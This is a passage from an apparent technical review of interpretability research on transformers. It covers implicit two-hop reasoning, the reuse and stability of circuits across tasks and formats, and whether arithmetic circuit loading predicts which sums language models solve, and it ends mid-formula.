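If the explanation is right, an uncombined fact should cause errors only in the second step. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern. With enough training, the models could answer questions that used an uncombined fact in the first step, but they always failed when it was in the second. The researchers also removed certain facts from the second step of the training questions but kept them in the first. The models then failed on questions that needed those facts in the second step, and did as well as before on the rest.

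Ye and colleagues also found that a model can contain the right information without being able to use it. Partway through training, their model could not yet answer questions that began with an uncombined fact. But the researchers could recover the correct bridge 98.6% of the time by taking the model's activity after the first step and having its later layers process that activity in another question. They recovered the bridge 99.9% of the time for facts the model could already combine.

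Success was better predicted by how similarly the model represented the same bridge across different questions. Ye and colleagues consider this similarity necessary but not sufficient for success, because the model must also have learned the second step.

Another prediction is that the problem goes away if the upper layers can use what the lower layers have stored. Wang and colleagues had already seen some improvement when layers shared parameters. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested models that run the same four layers several times. A model that ran them once never combined facts it had not seen combined, while one that ran them twice did. An ordinary eight-layer model found the bridge but failed at the second step, although it used as much computation as the four-layer model run twice.

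Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* with a model whose top four layers shared parameters with its bottom four. It answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was uncombined, and 84% when both were. A more modern design scored 83% and 54%. When the questions used real facts from Wikidata in ordinary language, scores on these two kinds ranged from 62% to 79%.

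These results make the storage explanation convincing for this type of model, because it predicts which questions will fail, and changing the part thought to cause the failures largely fixes them. Two further experiments show that the presence or absence of the circuit alone is a less reliable predictor of behaviour.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that share parameters across layers. The researchers added training questions in which uncombined facts came second. This produced models that did well on the original test without finding the bridge in their middle layers. They then taught these models, and others that had the normal circuit, 2,000 new facts. The models without the circuit memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. Looking inside the models revealed a difference that their earlier test scores had not shown.

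Models with the circuit could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question. But when the new fact was needed in the second step, they answered incorrectly, even though they had found the correct bridge (the answer to the first step).

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found the opposite: a model that gives the right answers without the two-step circuit. They trained ordinary transformers on single facts and on trivial examples in which the model only had to repeat the name of a bridge entity. The models could then answer two-step questions, though they had seen none in training.

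According to their analysis, the models did this by linking the subject directly to the final answer. The shortcut worked almost perfectly when the questions used one type of first fact, and less and less well as the number of types rose to nine. On the simplest data, it would have been wrong to predict that the models would fail because they lacked a two-step circuit.

### From small models to large ones

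At least one circuit studied in small models also matters in large ones. It contains an induction head, which lets a transformer continue a repeated sequence. If A, B, C appeared earlier and the text now reads A, B, the induction head helps the model predict C. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that passes information about each token to the next position.

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a two-layer model to copy repeated sequences and tested it on longer ones with different token frequencies. Its accuracy on the test sequences rose suddenly after about 2,000 training steps, just as the first layer's output became aligned with the input the second layer was using. A one-layer model, which can't combine two heads in this way, never learned to copy.

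Song and colleagues then removed the 50 strongest induction heads from several language models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This had little effect on ordinary tasks, such as working out which of two named people receives an object. When they replaced the names with arbitrary symbols, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. As with the bracket models, an ablation that had little effect on familiar inputs did much more harm on novel ones. When models solved maths problems step by step, however, removing induction heads hurt their performance on the original problems as well as on versions with symbols.

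The method of Li and colleagues may be harder to apply to a large model. They could recognise a hierarchical head because they already knew the nesting rule and what would violate it. Their five attention statistics don't depend on knowing the rule, but they trained the predictor that used them on 150 models whose answers to novel strings were already known. Someone assessing a single large model usually has neither a complete list of the rules it might follow nor a large group of similar models to train a predictor on. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less as models get larger.

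Even with small models, a list of possible rules can be incomplete. The bracket experiment was designed to distinguish two rules, but the researchers discovered a third, the first-symbol rule, by looking at how the models answered new strings. A forecast can't rely on this method because it has to be made before those answers are available.

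## Do language models reuse circuits, and can the reuse be measured reliably?

Researchers studying large language models often compare the circuits for different kinds of input instead of testing a list of possible rules. Early studies found a lot of reuse. Recent studies also find that language models reuse components, but show that the number of shared components measured depends heavily on the method, and that two circuits can overlap for reasons that have little to do with the task.

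### Early evidence of reuse

Much of the early evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019. Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap between GPT-2 Medium's circuits for identifying a recipient and for naming an object's colour. The two circuits share 25 attention heads, while random sets of the same sizes would share about two.

In both tasks, the model detects a word that appears twice, uses it to decide which word to copy, and copies that word with "mover" heads. The tasks differ mainly in the second step. In the recipient task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, which is the giver's. In the colour task, a different group of heads steers them towards the colour of the object in question.

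GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the three inhibition heads were also active on the colour prompts, but spread their effect over all the colours. When the researchers made these heads and one other act as they do in the recipient task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the recipient circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than the 78% figure because it shows that shared heads do the same job in both tasks.

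Other tasks shared much less with these two, with only 17% to 25% of the components for choosing a plausible end year for a war, or for naming a country's capital, also belonging to the recipient or colour circuit. The overlap between the recipient and colour tasks also seemed to shrink in larger models. They shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although some of the XL heads could still play the same role in both tasks.

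Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found that GPT-2 Small reuses four important attention heads to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing any one of them from the circuit cut performance by at least 27% on each type of sequence. One of these heads detects items that are in order, and another helps produce the next item.

In the larger Llama-2-7B, researchers removed the attention heads they had identified using sequences of months, then tested the model on two-digit addition. It got all 50 sums wrong, compared with about a third when they removed random heads. These heads evidently matter for addition as well as for months. However, the comparison with random heads doesn't show whether the heads are specific to numbers and sequences or necessary for almost everything the model does.

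Some evidence suggests that models reuse circuits across languages. Lan and colleagues report that the components they identified also affect how a model continues Spanish number words and months. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ferrando and Costa-jussà that the model Gemma 2B has consistent circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. The circuits shared, among other things, a direction in the model's activity that represents singular or plural in both languages.

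Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of letters and looked for attention heads through which the number of each letter affected the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then tested the heads on a task in ordinary language, judging which of two claims more reports supported. Removing eight heads chosen using only the letter strings lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points. Removing eight random heads, with the same number from each layer as in the chosen set, lowered it by 0.8 points.

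The reuse had limits even among the letter strings. The researchers chose eight heads for each of several ways of ordering the letters, then used activation patching to test them on the other orderings. A score of 1 means that patching fully reproduces the effect of changing the letter counts, and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the model alone. Scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so some sets of heads worked well on a new ordering, while others did worse than leaving the model alone.

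### When a reused circuit outperforms the model

A model can reuse all of a circuit's components on a new kind of prompt, and predictions based on that circuit can still be wrong. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to the usual explanation, the circuit finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the remaining one, Mary.

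The researchers then added "Mary was happy" before the final clause. Both names now appeared twice, so the method should have failed, but the model still preferred Mary about 89% of the time. The new circuit they found on these prompts contained every component of the original, and 92% of its connections overlapped. A third type of prompt mentioned Mary one more time. Its circuit also kept every component, with an 85% overlap in connections.

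These figures suggest that the original circuit explains the model's behaviour on the new prompts. To test this, Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit with the rest of the model neutralised and measured the difference between its scores for the right and wrong names, which the table shows.

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary mentioned once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
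| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The whole model's preference fell by about two thirds, while the circuit's hardly changed. This is because the test neutralises everything outside the circuit, which also removes the connections through which the circuit would detect that Mary's name is repeated. The circuit can then detect only John's repetition, which happens to lead to the right answer. In the whole model, a head that should suppress John divides its attention between John and Mary.

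Anyone relying on the isolated circuit would therefore have predicted that the extra sentences would not hurt performance. A reuse measure has to be checked against the whole model's behaviour on the new inputs, and a circuit that does better than the model is as much a warning sign as one that does worse.

### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani measured reuse among whole components and among single neurons. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic problems, the recipient task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They defined reuse as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.

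They also measured specificity, which is whether a circuit matters more for its own task than circuits found on other tasks do:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task after removing its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it after removing another task's circuit

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 49 on average. The gap is only 1 point, so the addition circuit is important for addition, but hardly more so than the other circuits. Li and Subramani repeated the measurements with two methods of scoring units. EAP-IG is a form of attribution patching that averages gradients between the two prompts, and RelP replaces the gradient with a different signal.

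| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Counting attention heads and whole MLP blocks suggests that a model uses nearly the same circuit for every prompt of a task, while counting neurons suggests that it uses a different one each time. The 88.6% figure also depends on the rule for forming the task circuit. If a component has to appear in every prompt's circuit instead of half of them, average reuse under EAP-IG falls to 38.5%.

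The 3.9% reuse is low, but it is well above chance. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits. The few neurons that do recur matter a lot for most tasks, but removing the recipient task's recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

The component results are the bigger problem for studies of reuse. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, far above the overlap of about 0.05 expected from two random circuits that each contained a tenth of the components. The average was this high even though the tasks include pairs as different as addition and science questions.

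MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Different tasks may use different neurons within a shared block, and some blocks may do general work that every task needs, such as turning words into a useful internal form. One of the three shared attention heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, which doesn't help explain how the model solves any task.

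Li and Subramani conclude that earlier studies, including Merullo's and Lan's, did not establish whether shared components reflect a shared method or are just needed for every task. This criticism is fair for the overlap figures but applies less to the repair of the colour circuit, which tested what the heads do.

Counting only the components that another task's circuit lacks doesn't generally solve the problem, because removing them usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from. Addition was an exception, as removing the components unique to its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

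Sparse autoencoder features offer an intermediate level of detail. They are directions into which researchers decompose a model's activity, with only a few active at a time, and each is often easier to interpret than a neuron. In preliminary tests on one model, circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits, but only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

### Different circuits that work alike

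Low overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words in a task were. The models saw five unrelated words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to predict the target. This requires the same copying whether the words are rare or common.

The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find each circuit, an algorithm went through the connections between components and removed those that hardly affected the output. They ran it three times per model for each of four frequency bands and for a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

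Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models and was statistically reliable in each. One natural interpretation is that the models process rare words partly through separate connections.

The researchers took the connections common to all the conditions and added those found for only one band. The added connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, which suggests they were not specialised for it. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

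Most of the structural variation came from the algorithm. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit did about as well on the others' test prompts as on its own. When a model has several workable routes, small differences in the data can change which one the algorithm selects. Researchers who run the algorithm once per condition can't tell this variation from a real difference between conditions.

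The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1% on the two bands of more common words, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

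They also checked that their tests, which had found no meaningful difference between rare and common words, could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components. The tests detected this difference. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

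Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component in it, including connections that the algorithm rejected. When the circuit consisted of the connections common to all conditions, this method raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only those connections. A circuit tested this way can therefore look almost complete even when much of the computation happens outside it.

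### Three sources of variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three reasons a measured circuit might change, each of which calls for a different response. The researcher may have drawn a new sample of similar prompts, rephrased the prompts, or moved from averages to single inputs.

Variation between samples comes partly from how the method scores connections. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each of K small steps between the two prompts. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the activity actually changes during that step:

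EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

new score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Here a_k is the activity after k steps and g_k is the gradient at that point. Suppose the activity goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second, with gradients of 0.1 and 0.5. EAP-IG gives 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30, because it weights the two gradients equally. The new score is lower, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.14, because most of the change happened where the gradient was small.

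Wu and colleagues located circuits on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts and measured how much the circuits overlapped. Circuits found with the new score overlapped at least about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, so some of the apparent instability of circuits is avoidable.

Rephrasing is harder to deal with because it can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues located a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 Small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers also found different circuits for different templates on two other tasks and in a second small model. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

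Wu and colleagues interpret the separate circuits as redundant algorithms for one task. The word-frequency experiment gives a reason for caution, because circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. But that experiment only changed the words in a fixed pattern, which is a smaller change than rewriting the sentence, and its circuits never came close to zero overlap. Running the circuit for one group of templates on the other group's prompts would settle whether the algorithms differ. Wu and colleagues describe one case in which patching a circuit from another prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. That suggests a real difference, but a single case doesn't show how common such differences are.

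Training models with most of their parameters set to zero did not clearly help. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap could mean that the models used one method for all the templates, or only that they fit more tasks into fewer components.

The variation between single inputs is mostly an artefact of the score. Researchers often calculate how unfaithful a circuit is as

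| 1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the model's output) |

where both changes are between the altered prompt and the original. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 20, which looks like a complete failure even though the outputs differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme scores arise like this, on inputs where the model's own output barely changes. Anyone who uses circuits to predict behaviour on individual inputs should therefore look at the difference itself as well as the ratio.

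### Certified circuits

If a circuit changes when a few examples change, one remedy is to keep only the parts that don't. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Locate a circuit on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions.
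4. Keep a component if it almost always appears, such as in more than 95% of the circuits, and reject it if it is almost always absent. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out.

The 95% has to hold after allowing for sampling error. The procedure then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that its decisions to keep or reject components would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

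r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the required share of circuits and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is only 1. Raising p to 0.9 increases r to 5, but leaves the discovery method with a tenth of the data on each run.

Certified circuits in GPT-2 Small matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on three familiar tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy on familiar photographs using 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits averaged 83% using 70%. Anani and colleagues also located new circuits using unfamiliar photographs of the same objects, and the certified ones generally overlapped more with their originals than the ordinary ones did.

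These gains in stability are useful, but they don't show that certified circuits better predict what the whole model will do. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the whole classifier scored 7%. The researchers tested the circuit for each class only on pictures of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would get a perfect score. On altered prompts for a hard version of the recipient task, GPT-2 Small scored 79%, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. As with the repeated names, the change affected the circuit less than the model.

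The guarantee also covers only a limited number of changes to the examples. It doesn't apply if someone replaces every prompt with one in a new format, which is the kind of change that matters when predicting how a model will handle new inputs. Anani and colleagues expect the procedure to work for larger language models but have not tested it on them.

### Checking a claim of reuse

Suppose a researcher compares a model's circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words, and finds an overlap of 0.45. To interpret this number, the researcher needs at least three others, all obtained with the same discovery method, circuit size and level of detail. Both circuits must be found with the same method because, in Li and Subramani's experiments, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different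 tasks.

An overlap of, say, 0.45 between a circuit for digits and a circuit for words can be compared with two baselines. The first is the overlap between random circuits with the same number of units in each layer, which might be 0.05. The second is the overlap between two circuits for digits, each found on a separate sample of prompts. If this second baseline is 0.60, a score of 0.45 is fairly close to the most the method could be expected to find. If it is only 0.45, the comparison provides no evidence of a difference between the formats.

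The researcher also needs to measure the overlap with an unrelated task, such as naming capitals. If that overlap is 0.40, most of the 0.45 probably reflects components that the model uses for many tasks. If it is 0.10, the 0.45 is much better evidence that the model uses some of the same addition-specific components for digits and words.

An intervention can then test whether the overlap reflects reuse. If the model reuses its digit circuit for words, removing that circuit should reduce accuracy on sums in words more than removing the capitals circuit or a matched random set of components does. When the overlap is low, the researcher can run each circuit on the other format's prompts to see whether the two work alike despite having different components. The researcher should compare the results with the whole model's answers, including its mistakes, because a circuit that gets every sum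 right doesn't predict which sums the model gets wrong.

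## Predicting which arithmetic problems a language model will solve

De Varda and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether reuse of a circuit predicts a model's successes and mistakes. They located the circuit each model uses for sums written in digits, then checked whether its use predicted performance on the same sums written in English, Spanish and Italian words. They compared circuit use with performance by format, by model and by individual problem.

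The 13 models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received one worked example and then had to continue a prompt in the same format, such as "44 + 22 =" or "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa". The 2,000 problems involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, each with two or three digits, and half required carrying.

### Locating the circuit from the model's own answers

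Researchers usually score a unit by how much it shifts the model toward the correct answer over a wrong one. This method works badly when the model is nearly always wrong, because it identifies units that would help produce the right answer instead of the units the model used.

De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers. Suppose it answers "forty-four plus twenty-two" with 64 and "forty-four minus twenty-two" with 20. The attribution scores then show which units make 64 more likely than 20 on the first prompt. Computing them doesn't require knowing that both answers are wrong. The researchers left out problems where the two prompts had different numbers of tokens, and problems where the model gave the same answer to both, since there were then no two answers to compare.

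They averaged each unit's score over the problems in digits and took the top 1% of units as the reference circuit. They found a circuit for each of the three languages the same way. They considered only MLP units at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The circuits therefore leave out all attention heads and everything the model does at earlier positions, which probably includes much of the conversion of "forty-four" into a number.

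### Comparing formats and models

The formats that shared more units with the digit circuit were also the ones the models handled better:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their units. For Italian, the fraction is about an eighth. Both overlaps are far above the chance level of 0.005.

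The order of the overlaps was the same in all 13 models, and so was the order of the accuracies, allowing for ties. The models are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 13 separate successes would be. They probably all learned from far more English than Spanish or Italian text, which could raise both overlap and accuracy in English even if sharing units did not improve accuracy. Overlap is also a poor guide to the size of the drop in accuracy, since it is nearly the same for Spanish and Italian, but accuracy in Italian is less than half that in Spanish.

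Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, found that models also tend to reason better in languages for which they have more maths-specific parameters. This measure includes all such parameters for a language, not only those it shares with another language.

The comparison between models provides weaker evidence. Models with more overlap between digits and English did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75 (p = 0.003). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish (p = 0.04) and 0.47 for Italian (p = 0.10, not statistically significant). These figures are very imprecise because they come from only 13 models. A 95% confidence interval for the Spanish correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.86. Only the English result would remain significant after a standard correction for running three tests. Differences in model size could also explain part of the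 correlation.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* gives another reason to be careful about comparing models. It measures how well a circuit reproduces a model's preference for the right answer, where 0 means not at all and 1 means fully. On sums written in English words, the circuit found using sums in digits scored 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 0.51 scored by the circuit found using the word sums themselves. In Gemma 2 2B, the digit circuit scored 0.36 and the word circuit 0.31. The digit circuit was thus about as good a substitute for the word circuit in both models, yet Llama got 85.2% of the word sums right and Gemma only 41.2%, counting just the first token of each answer.

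Much of what digits and words share in that experiment is not specific to calculation. In Qwen3-8B, the digit circuit scored 0.53 on sums in words, and a circuit for writing out a sum in words without solving it scored 0.42. These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found that such coarse descriptions tend to show more sharing than counts of individual units.

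### Predicting individual problems

For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues calculated the loading, the sum of its attribution scores over the digit circuit. They then correlated loading with success within each model. The correlation was positive and significant in 12 of the 13 models for English (median 0.38), 11 for Spanish (median 0.32) and 9 for Italian (median 0.29).

A correlation of 0.38 is useful but far from decisive. If the loadings roughly follow bell curves and the model solves 36% of the problems, this correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

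Low loadings also predicted failure more reliably than high loadings predicted success. At low loadings, accuracy was close to zero. At higher loadings, accuracy rose, but so did the uncertainty about the outcome, which the researchers measured as entropy. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is greatest, at 1 bit, when the chances are even. For example, a group of problems with 2% accuracy has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and a group with 40% accuracy has 0.97 bits.

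De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. This supports the claim that a model must engage the reference circuit to handle a new input as it handles familiar ones, but gives much less support to the claim that engaging the circuit is enough.

Some of the asymmetry may come from how often the models fail. The median model got 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so always predicting failure would be right 93% of the time. The English results are more informative because failure was less common. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose problems so that the model had solved exactly 80% in each format. Loading still correlated with success at 0.30 to 0.38. But they report only correlations for these samples, so it is unclear whether a low loading still almost guarantees failure when the model is usually right.

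A different experiment suggests that the asymmetry can reverse. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step. They traced how the model's internal features influenced each step and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the shape of the resulting graph. When they plotted the graphs' properties, the wrong steps were mixed in with similar correct ones, and they describe many of the errors as "near misses". But some regions of the plot contained only correct steps, so it was safe to predict that a step there was correct.

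Wrong steps were a small minority in their data, so regions without any are easy to find. Likewise, groups of Italian sums without any successes are easy to find. Whether failure or success is easier to predict may depend as much on the model's overall accuracy as on its circuits.

### Why a model can engage the circuit and still fail

One possible reason is that separate groups of MLP neurons compute the digits of the answer in parallel and independently, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports. A model could then engage most of its digit circuit on 347 + 285 but get the tens digit wrong, answering 622 instead of 632. The loading would be high, but the answer would count as a failure.

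A model can also contain information about the right answer that doesn't reach its output. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. In the last few layers, the probes could identify the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, although the model had got half of the sums wrong. To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, the researchers looked at an early layer, where probes could identify the two numbers almost perfectly but could not identify the sum with high accuracy. This suggests that the later layers contain at least partial information about the right answer, which the model sometimes fails to use.

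Representing numbers well internally may not be enough for harder problems either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained on addition. Improving how the model represented numbers internally did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on sums with more digits.

A model may also read a number correctly but fail to calculate with it. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave four large models from 2024 and 2025 the same arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. The models could usually convert the numbers into ordinary digits, but their accuracy on arithmetic fell by 66% to 87% on average. Of the prompt changes tested, adding a list of which symbol stands for which digit helped most. So even large models that know both the numerals and the arithmetic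 can fail to combine them. The results don't show whether the models didn't use their usual arithmetic circuit or used it on the wrong numbers. De Varda's method could in principle distinguish the two, at least in models whose internals researchers can access.

### Testing the link between loading and success

Attribution scores are approximations, so de Varda and colleagues repeated the test with real activation patching in all 13 models. They patched the whole digit circuit at once and measured how much of the model's preference for its original answer returned.

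More of the preference returned on problems the model had solved. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 model-format combinations, and significant in 32. Random units from the same layers gave much weaker correlations. This largely rules out the possibility that the main result is an artefact of the approximation.

The researchers describe this as evidence that the digit circuit causally drives accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Patching restores the model's original answer whether that answer is right or wrong. This shows that the units affect the model's answer, but the link between this effect and accuracy is still a correlation.

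They also asked whether the reference circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, they located a digit circuit using 1,600 problems the model solved correctly and another using 400 it got wrong. Loading on the circuit from solved problems correlated with success at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. The correlations for the other circuit were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10.

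De Varda and colleagues conclude that circuits from problems the model got wrong do not predict success in other formats. With 2,000 problems per format, correlations of 0.10 and 0.11 are probably not just noise, but they are too weak to be very useful. Part of the difference could be due to sample size, since an average over 400 problems is noisier than one over 1,600. A circuit located on 400 correctly solved problems would have been a fairer comparison.

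When the researchers used samples with 80% accuracy in every format, a circuit from any format, not only digits, predicted success in any other, with correlations of at least 0.26. A circuit from sums written in Italian, for example, could help predict which sums in digits the model would solve. De Varda and colleagues take this to mean that all four formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. Digits are still the obvious reference in practice, because they are the only format in which most of the models are usually right.

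Another explanation is that all these circuits contain units that matter for almost any task, and that the model uses these units more heavily on problems it can solve. The comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because units chosen at random are unlikely to be important for anything. Measuring loading on the circuit for an unrelated task would have been a better control.

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why their method works or when it should fail. They know which units two formats share but not what those units compute, a gap that the causal-variable methods of Huang and colleagues are meant to fill. Without a theory, it is hard to say whether the result extends to multiplication, let alone to tasks outside arithmetic. De Varda and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when a model is much better in one format than another, such as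 a model that writes better code in Python than in OCaml.

### Loading compared with probes and output entropy

Looking inside a model takes more work than looking at its output, so circuit-based predictions should offer something that simpler methods don't. For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with four alternatives. Two were probes trained to predict from the model's activity whether its answer would be correct. The other two measured confidence, one by the average log-probability of the model's own answer and the other by the entropy of its next-token predictions just before it answers. Entropy is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

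They put all five into one statistical model and estimated how much of the variation in success each accounted for. The table shows the results for loading and for entropy, the strongest of the alternatives.

| Format | Loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy predicted which problems the model would solve about as well as loading did in English, nearly four times as well in Spanish and almost twice as well in Italian. It is also much easier to obtain, since it takes a single run of the model, while a loading requires a suitable altered prompt, the model's answers to both the original and altered prompts, and a backward pass. Neither measure needs an answer key. Someone who only wanted to know which sums to double-check would do better to start with entropy.

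Loading remained a significant predictor in all three languages after the researchers accounted for the other four measures, so it contains some information that entropy lacks. It could be most useful for errors that a model makes confidently, though the experiment did not examine those separately.

Loading did at least as well as both probes in every format, even though the researchers had trained the probes on 2,000 problems with known outcomes. But that training used only sums in digits, on which the probes reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, and they lost much of their advantage when the format changed. Probes trained on sums in words might well have beaten loading, but training them would have required correct answers for those sums.

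Sun and colleagues' probes transferred better. After training on plain three-digit sums, the probes detected errors in the steps of word problems with about 85% accuracy. However, the model had to write each step as an equation in digits, so the format changed much less where the probes were applied.

Entropy isn't always such a strong baseline. When Zhao and colleagues tried to detect wrong steps in arithmetic, entropy had an AUC of only 0.60, the best method based on the model's output reached 0.76, and their classifier reached 0.92. But to catch 95% of the errors, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct steps too. It also needed labelled examples of the same kind of problem it was tested on. When they trained it on arithmetic and tested it on school word problems, its AUC fell to 0.57.

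Tracing a computation can also suggest how to repair it. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) but multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. Zhao and colleagues found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When they set it to zero, the model did the addition first and got the right answer. Entropy might have helped detect the error, but it would not have shown which feature to change.

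### Circuit stability across kinds of addition

Alan Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, varied the length of the numbers in addition problems while keeping them all in digits. The idea is that a model with a general method for addition should use much the same circuit for short and long numbers. A model that needs a different circuit for each length will eventually be given numbers of a length it has no circuit for.

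Sun avoids having to choose a cut-off such as the top 1%. Instead, every connection e in the model gets a score for each kind of problem, or subtask:

c(e) = average of (error without connection e − error of the intact model)

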